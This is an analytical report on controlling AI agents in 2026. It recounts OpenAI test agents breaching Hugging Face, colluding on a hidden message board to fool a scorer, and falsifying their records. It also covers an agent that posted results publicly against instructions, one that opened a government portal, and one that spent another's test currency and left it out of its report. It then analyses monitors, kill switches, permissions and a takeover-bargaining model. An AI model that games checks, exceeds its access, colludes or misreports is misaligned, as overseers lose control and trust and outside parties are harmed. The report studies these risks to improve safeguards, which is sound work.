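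The new terms keep model architecture off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. In the pilot, METR used architectural information to establish that models could not do long reasoning without writing it down, which was partly why it had confidence in monitoring. Anthropic could confirm that this holds for a newer model without revealing the whole design, but METR would have to take the company's word for it.

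## The Hugging Face breach and the faster shutdown that followed

Early in 2026, METR judged that AI agents could plausibly start seizing resources on a small scale but could not keep it going against a developer determined to shut it down. In July, agents at OpenAI took control of parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. For more than a week, OpenAI did not try to stop them because it did not know about the breach.

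### What the agents took

OpenAI describes the attack in an August 2026 technical report. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part. The agents were in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the most the models could do.

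Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging platform. They went from a first command on one server to high-level access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reported that they had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

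Some controls limited the damage. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single server and tried to use them to read more of the cluster, but Hugging Face's access rules blocked it. The agents also broke into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal confirmed that they had not breached its platform or isolation. At Hugging Face, the agents modified a private code repository, but the change never reached the running product. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

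The attack was expropriation on a much larger scale than ROME's cryptocurrency mining. It was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started these tests itself.

### Three weeks from the first alert to the stop

The agents had been misusing OpenAI's own systems for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The table uses the dates from OpenAI's report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
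|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of a shared internal service | Investigates an alert and lets the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service fail | Discovers the takeover, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | Asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
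| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials found at OpenAI match those stolen from Hugging Face | Connects its agents to the breach and blocks new runs of the test |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) distinguishes signs that OpenAI missed from signs that it failed to act on. The alert of 27 June belongs to the second group. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They then advised that the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet in late May. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not appreciate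 the significance of the messages.

OpenAI eventually blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and brought the rebuilt service online on 6 July, but the agents reached the internet again about 47 hours later.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew at that point that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. Safeguards on other companies' models then hindered its investigation because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own hardware to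 reconstruct the attack.

The holding time, T, was therefore about two and a half days for Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did nothing to shorten it. Hugging Face's staff were only partly responsible for keeping it that short, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. OpenAI began stopping its agents eight and a half days after the breach started, so T could have been more than three times as long if Hugging Face had been slower and the runs had lasted longer.

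### About 700 agents, and what they wanted

The outside investigators, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

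OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also used other channels, and METR's data left out a small part of the activity. Three people had six days to review far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. METR warns that those agents were often unreliable.

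ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's designers unintentionally included some impossible tasks, where the flaw can't be exploited in that way. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

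Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automated scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They therefore set up large joint projects to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and one of these led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about.

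OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts may partly describe different days, since the agents were already looking for test material on 8 July. But METR's account better explains the attack itself, because agents that could already produce every flag had little reason to steal a list of answers.

The agents' situation resembled the one the formula describes in one respect. An agent with an impossible task could not pass by working as instructed, so it gained almost nothing by cooperating if its only goal was to pass. Agents that had already seen a flag by improper means expected the scorer to disqualify them, and some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail, to get information for the others.

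The resemblance doesn't go much further. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face's servers were only a means of getting one. METR's account gives no sign that they intended to keep the servers or gave up a valuable future with OpenAI to attack them. Habit may also explain more of their conduct than calculation does. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for getting around missing tools in unintended ways, and that this behavior became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

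The breach is therefore weak evidence about how an AI weighs the value of cooperating (C) against the expropriation payoff (E), but much better evidence about how high E could have been. An agent that did want lasting power would have found the same openings, and OpenAI would have been just as slow to notice. Such an agent might also have hidden more carefully from Hugging Face.

The breach also shows how far separate limits on each copy can fall short. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. One agent coordinated others and gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI had designed its sandbox to hold individual agents, but it had to contain hundreds that shared what they found.

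The result doesn't apply directly to the products OpenAI sells. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, and they compromised systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. But developers have to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, so the remaining controls matter most in these tests.

### Noticing sooner

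T includes the time it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do, and stop the agents. OpenAI has since changed all three.

| Stage | July 2026 | OpenAI's later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days and 7 hours from the start of the breach to the alert | An alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity |
| Decision | 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stop | A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
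| Stopping | Until the next day to block all new runs of the test | No further model output 35 seconds after the order |

The first two standards come from OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). By then OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and was holding back its largest planned training run.

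Before the breach, OpenAI mostly monitored its internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models. In the new system, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning for unauthorized access, theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

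The first stage checks every action, whereas a reviewer who reads one in a thousand would leave most unchecked. The detectors may still fail to identify a seizure of resources. The 30-minute target starts only when the system detects something, so a seizure the detectors miss can continue for days without OpenAI missing its target.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, although the share varies widely between tasks. A company with a fixed number of processors would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to make room for it. An investor makes the same kind of sacrifice by building a smaller plant than would be efficient.

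In its technical report, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. METR did not check the claim because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the scope of its investigation.

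The agents had also tried to make their records misleading. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small successful falsifications, in which an agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It also says that the agents were trying to fool the automated graders and rarely tried to fool people. An agent with more ambitious goals would have good reason to try to fool people too.

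### How much of the work is under monitoring

Detectors can only catch misbehavior by agents that are connected to them. OpenAI requires the new monitoring during trial-and-error training and tests of any model that has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever anyone uses Astra with tools. Astra, then unreleased, was not involved in the breach, but OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI aims to extend monitoring to all work in which a model has tools.

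In October, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported that METR and Redwood Research had separately estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. For models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, they put the share at about 75 to 94 percent. The remaining 6 to 25 percent was outside the system altogether, and misconduct in the eligible traffic might still have gone undetected.

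The estimate is already out of date. The two organizations each sent one researcher for a review that ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review. It says it has since fixed the weaknesses the organizations found in its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the organizations were not free to disclose what it had removed.

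A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this share can matter. As in the earlier example, suppose cooperating is worth 10 units to the AI, and each day it holds seized resources raises its chance of keeping them for good. Suppose also that OpenAI ends a monitored seizure after one hour and an unmonitored one after eight and a half days, and that the AI can't tell whether its attempt is monitored.

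| Share of agent traffic under monitoring | E | Does the AI cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | No |
| 60% | 11.9 | No |
| 75% | 7.5 | Yes |
| 94% | 1.9 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.15 | Yes |

Raising the share from 75 to 94 percent cuts E by about three quarters. But an AI that could tell when it was outside the system would wait until then to act, and its E would be 29.6 whatever the share. A developer therefore has good reason to cover even the last few percent.

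### Deciding within half an hour

If the monitoring system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The 30-minute limit is an instruction to people, and nothing stops automatically when the time is up. When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still working on a way to end tests if paged staff did not respond. Until that exists, the limit depends on someone answering the page and being willing to interrupt a colleague's work.

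The rule's main effect is that when staff are unsure about a test, it now stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, whereas in June it would have kept running. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at about 12:33. The agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a company store at 14:43, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the underlying machines at about 16:00. The pause would probably have prevented both.

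It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, when the staff on call understood much of what the agents were doing. A hacking test is meant to produce attacks on software, so an alert about one can look like a sign that the test is working. Staff who reason this way could clear the alert as a false positive well within 30 minutes. OpenAI's answer is to decide in advance who can order a stop and which kinds of behavior staff must report to their superiors, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents.

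A low threshold for pausing will also produce more mistaken pauses. These barely weaken an AI's reasons to cooperate as long as its work resumes afterwards, but researchers who lose several hours of work each time may learn to clear alerts quickly to avoid interruptions, which would make the decision stage less reliable.

### Stopping within 35 seconds

A decision to stop a model is of little use if staff can't find everything it is running. After the breach, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

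OpenAI announced a system called Control Room on 9 November, partly to solve this problem. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. Every research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number linking it to an approved argument that the job is safe. The job attaches this number to each request for a model's output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing anything. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room denies permission and the job gets no more output.

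A job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

That would barely change T, because stopping accounts for only about 1 percent of the total if detection and decision each take the full 30 minutes. Hugging Face logged roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. At that average rate, the agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds, 150 in half an hour and 1,600 between the alert of 19 July and the first stop. In the example with invented numbers, removing the 35 seconds would lower E by about a thousandth of a unit.

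Control Room's complete coverage is more valuable than its speed. It covers all of OpenAI's research work that uses a model's output, including training, tests and data processing. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output, so an agent could not keep working by disabling it. Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds* reported that Control Room does not cover the models OpenAI serves to customers, although the company says it has separate tools for shutting those down quickly.

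Control Room and the monitoring system cover different work. If a research job uses a model less capable than Sol, OpenAI could stop it in 35 seconds through Control Room. But the monitoring system may not be required to cover that job, so OpenAI might not learn that it had a reason to stop it.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping a model's output does not stop programs that are already running. Control Room cuts a job off from the model but leaves the job's own code running. In July, agents had left their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, where OpenAI had no authority to delete them. Control Room could not stop an AI that had copied its weights to someone else's computers, because the software running it there would not check for OpenAI's permission.

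Later agents can also use what earlier ones leave behind, so ending the earlier agents' runs may not end their seizure of resources. On 19 July, after the first group's runs had ended, agents running on a different internal model found stolen key material that earlier agents had stored in OpenAI's systems, and used it to regain administrator control. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that models had used to communicate. Staff then had to rebuild much of the affected infrastructure.

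Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. These steps restored its control of its systems, but its private code had already been exposed. One agent had also downloaded a 731-megabyte private dataset belonging to a Hugging Face user. The owner's loss can last much longer than the AI's gain, and other people may still bear such losses even if a developer makes E very small.

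## Limited permissions in laboratories that hand more work to AI

Limited permissions reduce how much an AI agent can seize, which lowers both V, the value of a seizure it keeps, and g, its daily gain until shutdown. Rapid shutdown instead shortens the time the agent can use what it has seized.

Both can rise again even if the agent stays the same. In the earlier example, an AI expects 10 units from cooperating and 6.99 from a seizure. Suppose its employer likes its work and gives it a second project of the same size, with the passwords and processors the project needs. V and g double, so E, the expropriation payoff, doubles to about 14. The agent is no better at planning or hiding, and the developer would recover everything just as quickly, but the agent now expects more from seizing than from cooperating. An increase in access of about 43 percent would have been enough to raise E to 10,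 the payoff from cooperating.

If the agent valued the larger role twice as much, C would double to 20 and the agent would still cooperate. In Rajan and Zingales' account of the firm, an owner who rations access can wait to grant more until an employee has more to lose. AI developers usually widen an agent's access because they have more work for it, regardless of how much the agent stands to lose.

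### How much research the laboratories delegate

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI does nothing, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involvement. "Leads" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

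Anthropic based the ratings on internal messages and documents, and it says in its post that its models made the ratings. If Claude overrates AI's part in a project, the published share will be too high. Such overrating alone probably doesn't explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, but outsiders can't check the ratings.

The figure measures who does the work, not what the agents can access. An agent could lead a project with access to a single folder, but access is likely to grow with this kind of delegation. Someone who asks an agent to fix one function can say which file it needs, but people who hand over a whole research problem often can't predict which datasets, machines and accounts the agent will need. Granting too much access is then easier than dealing with repeated requests for more.

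In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor screens every action before it happens. The monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

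At OpenAI, agents also work more hours than people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. But people remained closely involved in the longer tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

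Because researchers still step in to steer agents, a permission request would often reach someone who was already following the task, so it would add little delay. As agents need less steering, each request will interrupt researchers more, and they will be more tempted to grant wide access at the start.

### Cases in which agents exceeded their authority

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which agents did things nobody had authorized. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions for participants and posted to a public code repository. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants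 had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

The model had made a decision about publication that was OpenAI's to make, and OpenAI could not make the method secret again. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents, then restored limited access with new safeguards.

In another case, an unreleased model searching for answers during a test opened non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company's chief strategy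 officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

The third case was closer to theft. On 26 June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, a task that required paying a small network fee. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet or permitted the model to spend from any account it found. The model considered whether it had permission, decided that the spending was acceptable partly because the test currency had no market value, and paid from someone else's account. It left the spending out of its final report. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September and published its account in October.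 In OpenAI's words, a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission".

The losses were small, and all three models, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, seem to have been trying to finish a task or get a better result. The cases are most useful as evidence about permissions. The public repository, the Medicare portal and the wallet were all outside OpenAI. Even if a company lists every file and account an agent may use, V can still be high if the agent can reach the internet, because it can then reach other people's property too. After the wallet case, OpenAI began monitoring all traffic in such work and alerting its security staff if an agent gets live internet access.

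When AI agents have wide access, checking what they did afterward is also expensive. Information Age reported that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents.

### Finished work against safe access

A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving agents very little access, but the agents would then finish less of their work. How much less depends on how the work is spread across the company's systems. The table continues the two-project example, in which full access gives an E of 14. The shares of tasks are invented, on the assumption that a few systems are needed for most of the work.

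| Share of systems the agent can reach | Share of its tasks it can finish | E | Does the AI cooperate at C = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 1.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 90% | 7.0 | Yes |
| 70% | 96% | 9.8 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 14.0 | No |

The developer in this example can keep the agent cooperative by giving up 4 percent of its tasks. If every system mattered equally to the work, the same limit would mean giving up 30 percent, and the developer would be under much more pressure to remove it.

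The table doesn't show what the agent does when it can't finish a task with the access it has. Ideally, it stops and asks. OpenAI found that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas its long-running model often kept trying to get past it. Narrow permissions create more of these obstacles, so they can lead a persistent model to make more attempts to exceed them. Limited permissions therefore work better if they include everything the task needs. The wallet case began with such an obstacle, and providing a wallet with a little worthless test currency would have cost OpenAI almost nothing and removed the model's reason to look for another one.

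OpenAI faced the same conflict with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October but shelved in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it was worse at staying within its authorized scope. It sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also reported what it had done less accurately than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and reporting.

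A customer who gives an agent access to a mailbox or a bank account relies partly on software that blocks forbidden actions and partly on the agent's own restraint. The less restraint the agent has, the more the software has to block, and the less access the customer can safely give it. An agent that finishes more tasks than another with the same access may still be less useful overall if customers have to restrict it more. If the agent also reports its actions inaccurately, the customer may not find out that it went too far.

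Shelving the release kept GPT-6.1 Astra away from customers' property. It did not by itself limit what the model could reach inside OpenAI.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had taken the much blunter step of pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to be working offline contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Taking away every tool lowers V and g about as far as permissions can, but it also stops the agents from doing the work the company built them to do.

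### Permissions for a task and standing access

Developers can also limit how long an agent's permissions last. Per-task permissions cover what one task needs and end when it ends, whereas standing access carries over from one task to the next. Suppose an agent works on 50 code repositories in turn, and permanently seizing each would be worth 20 units to it. With standing access to all of them, V is 1,000. With access to one at a time, the agent can still do all the work, but V is 20, and if g shrinks in proportion, E falls from 6.99 to 0.14.

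E falls this far only if the agent can't accumulate what it takes. If the agent copied something valuable from each repository and stored the copies where it could reach them later, it would eventually have material from all 50, because withdrawing its permissions doesn't delete the copies. The developer therefore also has to clear the agent's working environment between tasks and replace any passwords it has seen.

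Agents often get standing access without anyone deciding to grant it, because they run under the account of the person who started them. OpenAI reports that, in tests of the long-running model's new safeguards, the model detected that a machine it had been using was missing and, without good reason, began connecting to the same user's other machines. It also tried other employees' machines but failed to get in. The user's account still gave the model access to much more than its task required.

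The narrowest permissions would require a person to approve each action, which is impossible at Anthropic's scale. If each approval took ten seconds, a billion decisions a month would occupy more than 17,000 people full-time. Anthropic uses an automated monitor for this job instead, and it can check every action.

Checking actions one by one also fails against a plan that looks harmless at every step, a problem OpenAI encountered on long runs. In one test, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. After a security scanner blocked it, the model kept going and wrote openly that it was working around the scanner. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low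 severity. The replay used a small set of known cases, so new kinds of misconduct could be harder to catch.

### Restricting a single model

Permissions can also depend on the model. In August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the processors allocated to models of Astra's class in one kind of training fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

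On this evidence, restricting one model left few processors idle, though the figures don't show whether the research done on the other models was as valuable. The restriction also moved work to models with fewer limits. That is an improvement if those models could do much less with the resources they can access, but if they are nearly as capable, much of the reduction in what AI could seize at the company may be lost.

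OpenAI restricted Astra again when it released the model in September. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's launch post. If OpenAI had released the full capabilities to everyone, thousands of customers might have used Astra to find security flaws, and many would have given it access to the systems it was examining. A small group exposes fewer systems, and OpenAI can watch that group more closely, which should lower q and T as well as V. The restriction disadvantages people outside the group who wanted Astra's help to find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI said it planned to widen access later.

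Refusals are a good barrier against customers who ask for an attack, but it is less clear how well they prevent attacks that nobody requested. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can't show how often the public version would do this with its filters on, but it is a reason to limit what Astra can access, even for customers who never ask it to hack anything.

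### Dividing authority among agents

A developer could reply that delegating more work does not have to give any agent more to seize, because the developer can add agents instead of widening each one's access. The total resources that AI agents can reach would grow, but no single agent could take much of them.

Suppose ten copies of a model divide the work of the agent whose E was 14, and the developer would withdraw all ten if it caught one seizing resources. A copy acting alone would expect to gain only about 1.4, too little to justify risking all ten jobs, which are worth 10 in total to the copies' shared goal. But eight copies acting together, like the three in the earlier example, could expect to gain about 11.2, which is more than the jobs are worth.

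Dividing permissions among agents works only if the agents do not act together. OpenAI's agents acted together in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. Agents can cooperate this way without being copies of one model, though copies are more likely to share a goal.

Dividing authority gives the most protection when each part is useless on its own. If a payment needs approval from two agents, neither can steal anything alone. An agent with a tenth of a customer database, however, can still sell that tenth. The two-agent rule fails if both agents agree to the theft, so it is safer to give the second approval to a person or to a model from another developer.

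A developer can make such an agreement harder to reach by limiting communication between agents, but agents that share a project have to exchange code and results, and they could pass on a plan in the same messages. Anthropic's monitoring is meant to detect behavior that develops gradually across several agents, according to Mint. To do that, it has to connect actions that may each look harmless, among about 30,000 agents running at once.

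## How long the limits last as capability grows

Giving an AI agent wider access increases what it could seize. Even without wider access, V, the value of a seizure that the AI keeps, can rise because developers keep replacing their agents with more capable ones. A limit that makes cooperation the better choice today may therefore fail within months unless the developer keeps improving it.

### A rising prize against improving controls

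In the earlier example, cooperating is worth 10 units to the AI and a permanent seizure would be worth 1,000. The AI has a 1 in 200 chance of keeping what it takes, and a failed attempt brings it 2 units before shutdown. The expropriation payoff, E, is therefore 6.99, which is less than 10, so the AI cooperates.

Suppose that V doubles every four months and nothing else changes. Failed attempts contribute about 2 units to E, so the AI stops cooperating once qV, the part of E that comes from a permanent seizure, passes 8. Since qV starts at 5, V has to rise by 60 percent, which takes about 2.7 months.

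The developer can respond by lowering q, the AI's chance of success. If better monitoring and sandboxing halve q every eight months, qV takes eight months to double instead of four, and the AI cooperates for about 5.4 months. If the developer halves q every four months, qV stays at 5 and the AI never stops cooperating.

Cooperation also lasts longer if C, the value of cooperating, grows. This could happen if the developer gives the AI more of what it wants as its work becomes more valuable.

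| q | C | The AI stops cooperating after |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | 2.7 months |
| Stays the same | Doubles every year | 4.6 months |
| Halves every eight months | Stays the same | 5.4 months |
| Halves every eight months | Doubles every year | 22 months |
| Halves every four months | Stays the same | Never |

Slowly lowering q or raising C extends the limit by only two or three months, but doing both extends it by more than 19 months. This is because qV then doubles every eight months while C doubles every twelve, so qV takes a long time to reach C.

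A one-time improvement adds only a fixed delay. If the developer cut q to a tenth at the start and left it there, the AI would cooperate for 16 months. Another tenfold cut would add 13 months. Halving the agent's access once, so that V falls by half, would add four months. Halving access every four months would leave the agent with an eighth of its access after a year, so it could finish much less of its work.

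Cooperation lasts indefinitely if q halves every four months, but that pace is demanding, because q would have to fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,600 after a year and 1 in 12,800 after two. A chance that small would be very hard to confirm, since even METR's study of four companies could not distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100.

The example is also too favorable to the developer, because it holds g, the AI's daily gain until shutdown, constant. An AI that gets twice as much from the same resources should also gain twice as much per day. If g doubles along with V, halving q every four months is no longer enough, and the AI stops cooperating after about 5.3 months. The developer would also have to halve T, the holding time, every four months, from two days to six hours after one year and 45 minutes after two years. OpenAI's current standard already allows only about an hour once its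 monitoring picks something up. With much less time than that, people couldn't investigate an alert, and software would have to decide whether to stop the AI.

### When people can no longer impose enough cost

Mohseni studies a similar race for humanity as a whole. In his model, people and an AI bargain over how to divide all resources, treated as one unit. A seizure is only one possible outcome if bargaining fails. Four quantities determine how well people can do.

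- κ is the AI's capability, the amount of its goal that it achieves per unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people stop supporting it. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- γ is the cost that people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's full output.
- x_h is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

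An AI that does not care about people gives them resources only if it has to. Their help is worth 1 − θ to it, where θ is the share of its productivity it keeps without them, and avoiding conflict with them is worth γ. People can do better than before AI only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h, the share of resources they had then. For example, if an AI keeps 90 percent of its productivity without people and they can't harm it, it will give up at most 10 percent of all resources for their help.

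A fully independent AI has no need for help, so only γ is left. If it leaves people a share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it produces κ(1 − γ). It prefers to agree only if x is less than γ, so people can be better off than before AI only if

x_h < γ

The share of resources people need depends on how productive those resources are. In the function Mohseni uses for his calculations, this share, x_h, is 1/s, where s is the productivity of resources in human hands compared with before AI. If AI has made resources 20 times as productive, people can live as well as before on 5 percent of them.

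The other side of the condition shrinks as the AI improves, because γ is a fraction of a growing output. To show this, γ can be written as K/κ, where K is the amount of the AI's output that people could prevent. K is not part of Mohseni's notation. The condition then becomes

Ks > κ

If K and s are both 20, the limit is a capability of 400. At a capability of 100, people could reduce the AI's output by 20 percent and would need only 5 percent of all resources to be as well off as before, so there is plenty of room for an agreement. At 400, both figures are 5 percent. Above 400, the AI would rather accept a conflict than leave people as well off as before.

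If κ doubled every four months from 100, it would reach the limit in eight months. If s also doubled every eight months, it would take 16 months. κ would never reach the limit if s or K grew as fast as κ. Mohseni doubts that s can, because technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets. He accepts that AIs might not have such goals. An AI whose wants level off, like the risk-averse AI Forethought describes, would gain much less from taking people's share.

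Meeting the condition means only that an acceptable agreement exists, so the outcome could still be bad for people. An AI that is more patient than people, or acts faster, could leave them with no more than they would have if bargaining failed. Mohseni calculated the outcome for 16,384 combinations of parameters, assuming the AI would lose nothing in a conflict. When the AI didn't care about people, some division would benefit both sides in 62 percent of cases, but they reached one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

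People also need to act together to have much leverage over an AI. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several competing groups, each group gets no more than it would have without an agreement. A company's threat to cut off an AI's computing power is similarly weak if another company would supply that computing power instead.

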